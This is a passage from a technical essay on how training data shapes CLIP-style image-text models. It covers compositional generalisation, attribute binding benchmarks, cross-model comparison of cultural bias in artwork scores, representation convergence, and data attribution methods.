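To find the parts, they embed a caption for every combination of, say, three colours and two objects. The average of all six embeddings is $u_0$. The part for "green" is the average embedding of the "green" captions minus $u_0$, and they compute the other parts the same way. They call these parts "ideal words". An ideal word reflects what the word contributes across many captions, so it is not the same as the embedding of the word on its own.

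If a caption's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, an image's score with the caption is the sum of its scores with those vectors. This is why a model can match an image to a combination of words missing from its training data. Suppose that for a photograph of a straw bathtub, "straw" adds 0.03 to the cosine, "bathtub" adds 0.06, and "porcelain" and "hat" each subtract 0.01. "Straw bathtub" then gains 0.09, "porcelain bathtub" 0.05 and "straw hat" 0.02. The correct caption scores highest even if the model learned "straw" only from hats and "bathtub" only from porcelain bathtubs.

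The sums arise because CLIP's scores behave like logarithms of probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Trager and colleagues prove that the embeddings are exact sums if and only if the attribute and the object are independent given the image, under the model's probabilities. This means that once the image is known, knowing that the caption contains "bike" gives no further information about its colour word. Real captions will not satisfy this exactly, but the embeddings must still be sums if, for every possible image embedding, the ranking of colours is the same whatever the object in the caption, and the ranking of objects is the same whatever the colour.

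Representing captions as sums of ideal words also takes few dimensions. MIT-States is a collection of photographs, each labelled with an adjective and a noun. Its 115 adjectives and 245 nouns can form 28,175 combinations, and the sums for all of them fit into 359 dimensions. The CLIP model in this study has 768 dimensions, too few for 28,175 unrelated embeddings. The shortage of dimensions that prevents CLIP from reproducing every PMI value may therefore also lead it to represent combinations as sums.

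Sums of ideal words are a fair substitute for full captions, since replacing the captions with them loses little accuracy. CLIP chose the right adjective and noun for 7.7% of the MIT-States pictures with all 28,175 captions, and for 11.5% with sums built from 360 ideal words. On a collection of shoes, the ideal words did slightly worse than full captions, at 10.8% against 12.4%. Accuracy was low with both methods.

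It fails where a phrase means more than its words, as in the standard example "green house", where "house" changes what "green" means. Averaging can also cancel an association the model learned from its data. On a test with water birds and land birds against both water and land backgrounds, averaging each bird's caption over the backgrounds raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 45.3% to 64.6%.

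In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that, under standard training, a model can handle unseen combinations only if its embeddings are sums of parts, one per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. If the parts for "green" and "bike" were not at right angles, making a bike greener would also change how strongly it counted as a bike. They found this additive structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (which is trained on images alone). Models with more of it handled unseen combinations better.

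### Objects that never shared a caption

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for new combinations of objects in ordinary photographs. They used two standard search tests, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and 945 nouns that occur in the tests' captions. For each of five training sets, they used the counting method of Udandarao and colleagues to select the test items whose objects each appear somewhere in the training set, but never all in the same image-text pair. They then tested 11 CLIP models trained on these sets.

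When the models searched for a photograph from its caption, 17% to 44% of the items were new combinations. The right photograph was among the top ten results about as often for these as for familiar combinations. When the models searched for a caption from its photograph, they did slightly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

The frequencies of the separate objects predicted success. For a test item *x* with *n* objects, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

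$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \big(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}$$

An object with a million training pairs and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each. An ordinary average would put the first combination at about 500,000 and obscure how rare one of its objects is. The counts are multiplied because a search for two things succeeds only if the model recognises both, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the separate chances. Success rose steadily with the geometric mean, which extends the log-linear trend for single concepts to combinations missing from the training set.

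The image encoder may have seen many of the "new" combinations, those never counted in the same pair, because the counting method requires the caption and RAM++ to agree. For example, a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, captioned "my dog", does not count as a pair containing both objects. The share of new combinations in the search from photographs, 89% to 98%, also suggests this. The paper attributes that share to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. For items with three objects, any two may also have appeared together.

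A search engine can also do well on this task without representing how objects relate, by finding pictures with a dog and then, among those, pictures with a bicycle. Combinations from everyday photographs are seldom strange, which may be why this study found so little of the penalty that Qu and Xie measured for familiar objects in unlikely combinations.

### Chocolate beavers

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah study much stranger combinations in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024). They paired each of 140 adjectives with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 combinations, including a chocolate beaver, a fluffy warplane and a transparent cash machine. People discarded pictures that did not clearly show both the object and the attribute.

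The team then searched LAION, CommonPool and two smaller families of data sets, and dropped every combination whose two words appeared anywhere in the same caption. They also dropped pictures for which they found a close match there. This check is stricter than the one in the photograph study, because a caption that mentions a beaver and, in another clause, chocolate is enough to rule out the chocolate beaver. About 21,000 combinations and 60,000 images remained.

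Each model had to choose the right adjective and noun from all 21,000 combinations. The models scored between roughly 40% and 75%, far above chance. These scores are the best evidence that CLIP can combine an attribute and an object that it has not seen together.

Some of that accuracy comes from recognising the object alone, which narrows the choice to about 21 combinations on average. The pictures may also favour CLIP, because Stable Diffusion models, including the one used here, encode prompts with CLIP text encoders, and because the human check removed combinations the generator could not produce. The combinations are certain to be absent only from the public data sets, since nobody outside OpenAI or Google can search WebImageText or WebLI for them.

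The composition of the training set mattered more than its size. A model trained on the CLIP-filtered part of CommonPool did better than one trained on the whole pool, which has about 7 billion more images. Among SigLIP models trained on WebLI, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do slightly worse on the new combinations.

Abbasi and colleagues found that models were more accurate when their embeddings were more disentangled, meaning that separate dimensions carried the object and the attribute. Text embeddings were more disentangled than image embeddings. The researchers suggest that the separation comes from language, which has separate words for objects and attributes, and that training to match images with texts passes it on to the image encoder. Their mathematical argument for this assumes that the parts of the text are already independent. The evidence is a correlation across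 models that also differ in size and data, so it is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

### Training without drawings

These studies all test existing models on unusual images. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) instead removed a whole kind of image from the training data. CLIP was known for recognising objects in paintings and sketches much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise beyond photographs or had simply seen many paintings and sketches during training.

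They started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which has about 200 million pairs, and labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of real surfaces, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in a cartoon. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, with a threshold strict enough that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set were correct. This gave LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million paintings, drawings and graphics. They left out images the classifiers couldn't place confidently, which made up nearly two-thirds of the data.

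The team trained the same kind of CLIP model from scratch on four sets of 57 million image-text pairs. They tested the models on five collections of photographs and seven of renditions, after removing images that belonged in the other group.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
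| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Swapping in 13 million renditions restored all the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Swapping in another three million added little. The random sample reached the same accuracy on renditions with far fewer of them, an estimated 4.5 to 8 million, or 8% to 14% of its images. It also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped.

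On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random samples, whether the sets had 4 million pairs or 57 million, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap. Training on photographs still carried over to renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests.

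So the ability is weak but not absent. The test collections have 200 to about 1,000 classes, so 17.8% is far above the accuracy from guessing, which would be well under 1%. The true figure for a model that has never seen a drawing may be somewhat lower, because an error rate of 2% would leave more than a million stray images in LAION-Natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects the two sets show. If people draw cats more often than they photograph them, some of the recovery came from the extra images of cats rather than from the style.

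### Sketches of dogs, given sketches of cats

A model might not need a drawing of every object if drawings of some objects teach it how to interpret drawings. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers suggests this. They removed about 12 million LAION images that closely resembled the test images, and accuracy barely fell. The new classifiers showed that around 11 million renditions had remained in the data.

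In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs of every class, along with images in other styles. They then tested the models on sketches of classes whose sketches they had left out of training.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the held-back classes |
|---|---|
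| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes on the candidate list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of things not on the list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the held-back classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles improved the model's performance on sketches, even when the training data contained no sketches. Adding sketches of things outside the candidate list improved it further. Together, these additions closed about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on the full data.

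The third row is surprising because adding sketches of other classes on the list made the model slightly *worse* on the held-back ones. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of the other classes, the model treats being a sketch as evidence for those classes, and becomes more likely to label a sketch of a dog "cat". This is another effect of co-occurrence, here between a style and a word. Adding some examples of a missing style can therefore make a model worse if they cover the wrong classes.

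What models learned about classes in other styles barely carried over to Quickdraw, which consists of crude doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the others. The researchers first attributed this to captions that named the style, since these could encourage the model to keep doodles apart. Without such captions, the doodles' embeddings moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the held-back classes was lower still, at 0.7%. Inside the image encoder, doodles still shared fewer neurons with other styles than those styles shared with each other. The model had apparently learned doodles as a separate subject, so what it knew about photographs of dogs did not help it recognise doodles of dogs.

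### A proof that some abilities exclude each other

If some failures come from the design itself, no training set can repair them. *Is CLIP ideal?* sets out to prove this for any model that, like CLIP, compares embeddings of length 1 by cosine. It defines four conditions, for objects *x*, *y* and *z*:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic content | An image of *x* is closer to the text "x" than to "y". An image of *x* and *y* is closer to "x" than to the text for an absent *z*. Two images of *x* that differ in an attribute or in location are closer to each other than to an image of *y*. |
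| 2. Attribute binding | Images of *x* with attribute *a* and with attribute *b* have different embeddings, and the first is closer to the text "a" than the second is. An image of *x* with *a* and *y* with *b* has a different embedding from one of *x* with *b* and *y* with *a*. |
| 3. Space | Images with *x* in different places, or with *x* and *y* in different relations, have different embeddings. An image of *x* and *y* is closer to one of *x* and *z* in the same arrangement than to one of *x* and *z* in another. |
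| 4. Negation | "Not x" is further from "x" than from any other text. An image of *x* is further from "not x" than from any other text. "Not x" and "not y" are closer to each other than "x" and "y" are. |

According to the abstract, no such space can satisfy any two of these conditions at once, but the argument in the paper is only that a space that satisfies condition 1 cannot satisfy condition 2, 3 or 4.

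For binding, the proof starts by finding the best place for an image of two objects. It looks for the point with the highest total similarity to the two objects, minus the similarity to all others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added up, that point lies exactly midway between the two objects. Next, an image of a red car must stay close to the average car but lean towards the text "red", so its embedding is mostly "car" plus a little of "red". If "red" is equally related to cars and balls, the amount of "red" is the same for both. With *i* for image embeddings and *t* for text embeddings, a picture of both objects is then

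$$i(x_a, y_b) = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)}{2}$$

where δ, *p* and *q* are small numbers. Nothing in the formula records which object has which attribute. A red car with a black ball gets the same embedding as a black car with a red ball, which violates condition 2.

According to the paper, the vector for the negated text "not x" has to point in exactly the opposite direction from the vector for "x". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not x" and "not y" are only as close as "x" and "y", but condition 4 requires them to be closer.

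The argument is weakest where it moves from "closer" to "as close as possible". Condition 1 requires only that the right text be closer than the wrong ones, and an embedding can meet it without being at the exact midpoint. Suppose each pairing of an object and an attribute adds a small component in its own direction, so that a red car's embedding includes a little "red-car" as well as "red" and "car". The two pictures then have different embeddings, and if the components are small enough, every inequality in conditions 1 and 2 still holds. The paper argues that its result holds under random disturbances, but these components would not be random.

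A similar change fixes negation. If all "not" texts also share a direction, "not x" and "not y" move closer together, while "not x" still points away from x and "not y" from y.

The proof therefore applies only to a space tuned entirely to which objects are present, and does not rule out compromises. Experiments support this, since the model that Gurung and colleagues trained on ideal captions distinguished swapped attributes at least 98% of the time with ordinary cosines. There may still be a trade-off, because with thousands of objects and attributes, the extra components would have to share a few hundred dimensions with everything else.

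### Binding that one matrix recovers

Real CLIP embeddings do not collapse as the proof predicts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tested OpenAI's CLIP on computer-drawn scenes with two simple shapes. It trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of one particular shape from the embedding of the whole scene. On colour-shape pairs missing from their training examples, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with 12% for guessing.

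A classifier given only the two colours present can get half of these right by picking one. For comparison, the researchers trained encoders to register colours without linking them to shapes, and classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The advantage over these figures, 30 and 15 points, is a better measure of binding than the advantage over guessing.

CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. The researchers then trained a single matrix *A* to adjust the text embeddings, so that the score became $v\cdot At$ instead of $v\cdot t$. They used swapped captions as wrong answers, as NegCLIP does, but left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy rose to 95%. When the model had to find the right caption among all those in the data set, accuracy rose from 36% to 93%.

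No matrix could have done this if swapped scenes had identical embeddings, so a failure in the scores does not prove that the training set failed to teach the distinction.

The repair only partly worked on real photographs. Training the matrix on COCO raised accuracy on the SugarCrepe test's captions with swapped elements from 62% to 74%, while training it on Conceptual 3M raised accuracy to 68%. Recognition of single objects became slightly worse, which would fit a trade-off between content and binding.

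*Is CLIP ideal?* proposes a remedy that also leaves the encoders unchanged. The method computes the cosine similarity between every word and every image patch, then feeds the resulting table to a small network trained on about 20,000 examples. On a four-option test of spatial relations, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7%.

### Scores in late 2026

The models that most people use don't include such repairs. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), published in October, tests 22 two-encoder models on 80 realistic computer-generated scenes, each with about 22 edited copies. Each edit changes one thing, such as turning a red tin blue, and the captions differ only in the matching phrase. On average, an edit changes 8% of the pixels. In several earlier tests, the two images in a pair came from different scenes, so about 97% of the pixels differed, and a model could often use other clues to match the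 images to their captions.

For each edit, a model scores both images against both captions. It passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scored at random would pass one time in six, or 16.7%.

| Model | CompoSET | BiVLC, an earlier test with less similar images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (small) | 4.4% | 47.2% |
| NegCLIP (small) | 7.0% | 55.3% |
| LAION-trained CLIP (medium) | 7.8% | 53.3% |
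| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 53.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | 13.9% | 49.5% |
| Random scores | 16.7% | 16.7% |

No model beat random scores. The models can often detect that a colour such as blue has appeared, but they cannot identify which object has it. They passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time when an edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the time when an edit swapped the colours of two objects.

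Delisle and Perona infer from the very low scores on swaps that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but the scoring rule allows a milder explanation. Suppose the original caption scores 0.250 with its own image and 0.249 with the edited one, while the new caption scores 0.230 with the original image and 0.231 with the edited one. Each caption scores higher with its own image, so the model has registered the edit correctly. It still fails because the original caption scores higher than the new one with both images. When the images are nearly identical, any general preference for one caption will outweigh the effect of the edit, and a model can easily score worse than random numbers would. *CompoSET* shows that the scores are useless for this kind of search, but it doesn't show that the embeddings lack the distinction.

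DreamLIP is the exception on colour swaps, scoring 18.6%, well above the other models. With 104 colour swaps in the test, however, that score is not clearly above chance. DreamLIP was trained on only 30 million images, each with a detailed machine-written caption from which several shorter ones are drawn during training. Its training method also differs from that of the other models, so the captions may not fully explain its higher score.

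Systems that process the image and the text together can do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the images and captions as questions, passed 42.5% of 200 sampled edits. The scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the edits are visible enough for a model to detect.

### What "does not determine" can mean

The weak reading holds, but it would hold equally for a model trained on random pairs. The strong reading is false as a general claim, because a model trained without drawings loses more than half its accuracy on them, and training on doodles of some things barely helps a model recognize doodles of others.

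There is good evidence that models are not limited to the combinations in their training set. A model that has seen enough beavers and enough chocolate can often recognise a chocolate beaver, because its embedding of the combination is roughly the sum of the two. Addition does not help the model tell which object has which colour, because the sum is the same either way. It works for styles only to the extent that the image encoder processes them with the same features as photographs.

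A model still depends on its data when it represents a new combination, because the parts it adds together come from the training set. The part that is rarest in that set limits how reliably the model can represent the combination.

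## Comparing models to find out what the data caused

The most reliable way to show that training data caused something in a model is to change the data and retrain the model. Boisnard could not do this because OpenAI and Google have not released the training data for two of his three models. Instead, he compared models that were already trained and proposed the quasi-archive hypothesis to explain why they disagreed. How strongly the disagreements support this hypothesis depends on what his scores measure and how else the models differ.

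### Three models and 301 artworks

Boisnard collected 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century, some of them non-Western. (One of his charts gives the number as 303, which fits the published percentages slightly better.) He scored them with OpenAI's CLIP, with an OpenCLIP model trained on the English part of LAION-5B, and with SigLIP, which was trained on Google's WebLI.

Each score is a position on a semantic axis, a direction between the embeddings of two opposed phrases. One axis runs from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged". For an artwork with embedding *v*, the score is

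$$a = v\cdot t_{\text{political}} - v\cdot t_{\text{apolitical}}$$

A positive score means the artwork is closer to "political engaged". The idea comes from word embeddings, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Boisnard then compared the shares of works with positive and negative scores.

| Share of works on the side of | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP/LAION | SigLIP |
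|---|---|---|---|
| "political engaged" | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| colonialism, exoticism, otherness | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| subversion, protest, critique | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| human body or face | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |

The opposite pole of the "colonial" axis consists of words such as "aesthetic", "decorative" and "timeless". The opposite pole of the body axis is buildings and landscapes.

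The most striking difference between the models was in how they scored African masks. Four of the ten works that SigLIP placed closest to "political engaged" are masks, including the top two, which scored 0.052 and 0.050. OpenAI's CLIP placed all fifteen masks on the apolitical side, and its highest-scoring works were by artists such as Kirchner, Kosuth and Otto Dix.

Boisnard suggests that SigLIP's training captions often described African art in terms of colonialism, resistance or identity, and Western art in terms of style and technique. He also suggests that SigLIP put so few works on the colonial side because WebLI contains too little postcolonial criticism. Both could be true, since masks are a small part of the collection, but the first explanation relies on postcolonial themes being frequent in the training data and the second on their being scarce. Nobody outside Google can check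 either one because WebLI is not public.

### Where zero falls

In OpenAI's CLIP, one of the masks has a cosine similarity of 0.1392 with "apolitical neutral" and 0.1365 with "political engaged". Subtracting the first from the second gives a score of −0.0027, so the mask is labeled apolitical. If "political engaged" scored 0.003 higher with every picture, the mask's score would be +0.0003 and its label would change to political, although the mask itself had not changed.

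Small offsets of this kind are likely. Hardly anyone captions a picture "apolitical neutral", and both cosines are far below the roughly 0.3 of a well-matched caption, so neither phrase fits the mask. Replacing "engaged" with "committed" could easily move the scores by more than 0.003. Boisnard accepts that other wordings would probably give other results, and sees this as further support for his view that closeness in the space differs from similarity in meaning. This sensitivity to wording also weakens any conclusion drawn from the percentages.

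An offset of 0.003 would flip only two of the fifteen masks, and flipping all of them would require an offset of 0.028. But the whole range of scores is narrow. OpenAI's CLIP scores run from 0.027 for the most political work to −0.032 for the least. The LAION model's scores run from 0.019 to −0.146, so they lie almost entirely below zero, and even several of Ludwig Meidner's paintings are among its ten least political works.

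On an axis from "deep shadow underexposed darkness" to "bright overexposed highlight luminosity", OpenAI's CLIP put 97.7% of the works on the bright side of zero. The collection includes many dark paintings, so zero clearly does not mark medium brightness. The ranking was more sensible, with Hopper's *Night Shadows* and two works by Meidner at the dark end. But Kosuth's neon signs, photographed against black, ranked among the brightest, which Boisnard attributes to the word "neon" in captions.

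Even an ideal model would have no natural zero. If its scores equalled pointwise mutual information, an artwork *x* would have the score

$$\frac{a(x)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{p(\text{political}\mid x)}{p(\text{apolitical}\mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(\text{political})}{p(\text{apolitical})}$$

where τ is the temperature. A score of zero means that political captions are as common for this work, relative to apolitical ones, as they are in the whole data set. Suppose a collection adds so many news photographs that political captions become twice as common overall, while the captions of artworks stay the same. At a temperature of 0.01, every artwork's score then falls by 0.007. The LAION model's 4% could therefore reflect a large amount of political material elsewhere in LAION, and not how its captions describe art.

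Subtracting each model's average score over the same artworks removes any constant offset, and dividing by the standard deviation puts models with wide and narrow ranges on one scale. The second step matters because a wider spread only means that the artworks' scores are farther apart, which would also happen if a model distinguished the artworks more clearly. Boisnard instead takes the LAION model's wider spread (an average standard deviation of 0.044, against 0.014 for SigLIP) as a sign of unstable associations.

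SigLIP leans towards subversion, with 85.8% of works scoring above zero and a standard deviation of 0.013. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average is roughly 0.014. An offset of that size from the wording would be enough to produce the entire lean.

The difference between the models on masks remains after this treatment. A third of the works score above zero in OpenAI's CLIP, but no mask does, so every mask ranks outside the top third. In SigLIP, four masks rank in the top ten. A constant offset between the models' scores can't explain this difference in rank, so the masks are better evidence than the percentages. The result still comes from one pair of phrases, and repeating the comparison with a dozen synonyms would show how much it depends on that wording.

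### Emergent bias

Boisnard distinguishes his findings from two familiar kinds of bias. Statistical bias is a measurable departure from a reference distribution, such as too few pictures of some group. Normative bias is a departure from an ethical or political standard. Both require something to compare against, and there is no standard for how political a Vermeer should be, so he proposes a third kind, "emergent bias", which forms as associations become entangled in the embedding space. He holds that it cannot be reduced to the statistics of the data, that it can be detected only by comparing models, and that correcting it would require a different architecture.

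Irreducibility is plausible if it means only that simple counts do not predict everything. For instance, the gender balance of the people pictured with a word predicted only 60–70% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations. But more complicated statistics of the data might account for some of the rest, so a bias that simple counts fail to predict may still come from the data.

The claim about architecture is harder to defend. Fine-tuning on different captions has changed how CLIP models handle negation and word order, even though their architecture stayed the same. Boisnard himself writes elsewhere that such biases could in principle be corrected, but that this would take more resources than are now available.

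Comparing models also cannot reveal a bias that they all share. All three models put about 70–77% of the works on the order side of an axis from order and harmony to power and domination. They might agree because of the art itself, a habit common in web captions, or the words chosen to define the axis. When models disagree, the comparison doesn't show which of them is unusual.

Boisnard concedes that the models also differ in more than their data. His two CLIP models offer the fairest comparison because they share a loss function and a type of image encoder and differ mainly in their data. They are 12 points apart on the colonial axis and 8 on the body axis, whereas SigLIP, which also uses a different loss function, is at least 45 points from either model on both axes. The largest gaps therefore come from the comparisons that are least able to isolate the effect of the data. However, the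 two CLIP models differ by nearly 30 points on two other axes. On the political axis, the LAION model's scores are far off centre. On the axis from the ideal body to violence and trauma, OpenAI's CLIP put 87.8% of the works on the trauma side, compared with 59.7% for the LAION model.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compares 131 CLIP models trained on 26 data sets with 55 architectures, using 26 established tests of association. With so many models, it can compare the influence of data, architecture and size. Models trained on data that had passed through sophisticated filters designed to improve accuracy tended to be more biased. The study is still observational, because developers do not combine data sets and architectures at random.

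### Studying pictures and models together

Some art historians see the difficulty of separating a picture from the model used to analyse it as a subject in its own right. Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, argue that analysing images with a model like CLIP requires also criticising the concepts built into it.

One study used CLIP to compare 10,000 Google Street View images of Paris with the caption "A photo of Paris". Scores were highest in the centre, around landmarks and grand boulevards, and fell towards the outskirts, where CLIP's best matches for Los Angeles were found. Since all the images showed Paris equally, the map of scores reflects both the city and the way it is pictured online, which owes much to tourism.

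In another experiment, Impett and Offert scored 1,000 works from the Art Institute of Chicago against "naked" and "nude", a distinction with a long history in art criticism. They plotted the two similarities on separate axes instead of subtracting one from the other. Most works lay near the diagonal, because a work that matched one word well usually matched the other. Paintings of reclining women tended to fall on the "nude" side and classical statues of men on the "naked" side. Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso scored highest on both, and they take this as a sign that CLIP is biased towards photography.

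The plot keeps information that a single axis discards. A work with a similarity of 0.14 to both of Boisnard's political phrases scores zero on that axis, and so does one with a similarity of 0.30 to both, although the phrases fit only the second. The diagonal is also a better reference than zero because it shows what is normal for the collection.

In *Vector Media*, Impett and Offert (2025) describe the path from training data to model as "messy and indirect" and call for studying embedding spaces alongside data sets. Boisnard agrees and extends their programme to comparisons between models. The programme is a sound guide to interpretation because it discourages treating a score as a fact about a painting, but it does not provide a way to determine how much of a model's behaviour comes from its data. For example, CLIP's representation of Paris could come from captions that name the city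 mainly under pictures of landmarks, and anyone could test this by counting captions in LAION.

### Do models converge?

A well-known hypothesis from Huh and colleagues seems to contradict Boisnard. They propose that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They call this shared model the Platonic representation. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

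One study compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, it found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then measured how many image-caption pairs the two sets shared. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where identical neighbours would score 1 and chance would give about 0.01.

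The hypothesis is compatible with cultural bias. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases of their data more accurately, without removing them. Their mathematical argument also requires images and texts to carry the same information, and they acknowledge that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Political engagement is similarly hard to convey in an image, since much of what makes a painting political is not visible in it.

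Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence between vision and language. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of items between models and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

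Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on neighbours. In a collection of about 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a car may be the only other vehicles. When they searched 15 million LAION pairs, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in which alignment depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

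These tests mostly compare models trained on images with models trained on text. Boisnard's three models were all trained on both, so *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* is more directly relevant to his results. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) looked for a rotation that would map one contrastive model's space onto another's, using pairs such as OpenAI's CLIP with a LAION-trained CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP with SigLIP. After a rotation and a shift of the average, the two models' embeddings of the same pet photograph had a cosine of about 0.8 to 0.9, compared with nearly zero before. The same rotation, found from images alone, also aligned the text embeddings. Part of the similarity comes from the shift, since all image embeddings in such a model point in roughly similar directions, but the transfer to text is hard to explain unless the spaces have similar shapes.

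Two models can share a geometry and still give different results for the same artworks. Rotating a space changes no angles, and shifting all the images by the same amount adds the same constant to every artwork's score on an axis. If two models differed only in these ways, they would rank the artworks identically, but one could place 4% of them above zero and the other 59%. Most of Boisnard's percentages are therefore compatible with convergence.

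The different rankings of the masks require the spaces to differ in shape, but only slightly. Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.85 are 0.55 apart, about ten times the highest political score in any of the three models. Gupta and colleagues tested everyday classes such as pets and textures, where the correct answers are far apart. Even if two spaces match on beagles and pugs, a difference of 0.03 between two abstract phrases in one space may well not appear in the other.

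*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures agreement among vision models one image at a time, and finds that the choice of images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. Models can therefore have high average agreement over many pictures and still disagree sharply about a few masks.

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theory of why data sets might matter so little. They treat each data set as a selection from one common pool, where a pair's chance of selection is the product of a factor for its image and a factor for its text. They further assume that the average text factor is the same for every image, and the average image factor is the same for every text. Under these assumptions, ideal models trained on any two such data sets have the same scores up to one constant.

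The further assumption is doubtful, because a filter that removes news photographs also removes political captions. Without that assumption, the same calculation gives each image and each text its own constant. On a semantic axis, the image's constant cancels, and the constants of the two phrases combine into one shift for all artworks. Selecting images and texts separately would therefore move the zero point without changing the ranking. The ranking in an ideal model can change only if the data sets pair images with captions differently, which is the kind of difference Boisnard has in mind. CLIP filtering can create this difference because it scores each image together with its caption.

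### What each method can establish

The methods in this field differ in how closely they tie a model's behaviour to its data.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing one model | The model has an association | Whether other models have it, and where it came from |
| Comparing finished models | The association varies between models | Which difference between the models is responsible |
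| Correlating scores with data counts | The association follows the data across many concepts | Whether something else shapes both |
| Editing test images | A particular feature of the picture changes the score | Why the model responds to that feature |
| Attributing results to training examples | Certain pairs probably contributed | What the model would be like without them |
| Retraining with only the data changed | The change in the data alters the model | Whether the same holds for other data and larger models |

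The order is rough. Editing an image is a true experiment, so it gives firmer answers than a correlation, but only about how the picture affects the model. Pasting a muffin onto a photograph of a rifle can show that the muffin misleads CLIP, but you still need to count captions to learn that they seldom mention the two together. A count can also rule out an explanation with little effort. If LAION's captions for African masks turned out to be no more political than its captions for European paintings, there would be little reason to attribute a difference in the LAION model to captions.

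Attribution methods aim to identify the training pairs behind a result. The direct method is to remove a pair, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of pairs is impossible. *INFCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) estimates a pair's contribution from embeddings alone. The score is high when the image and caption match well, when both resemble the target, and when the caption differs from what the model would predict for such an image. On Conceptual 3M, the scores took less than a minute to compute and correlated with two slower measures of influence.

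To check the scores, Ki and Chung removed the pairs that ranked highest for ImageNet and trained new models. Without the top 10%, accuracy fell from 16.37% to 9.17%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 15.04%, and removing the pairs with the best-matching captions, to 14.85%. The scores identify useful pairs, although Ki and Chung describe the method as a way to value data, not as a direct estimate of influence.

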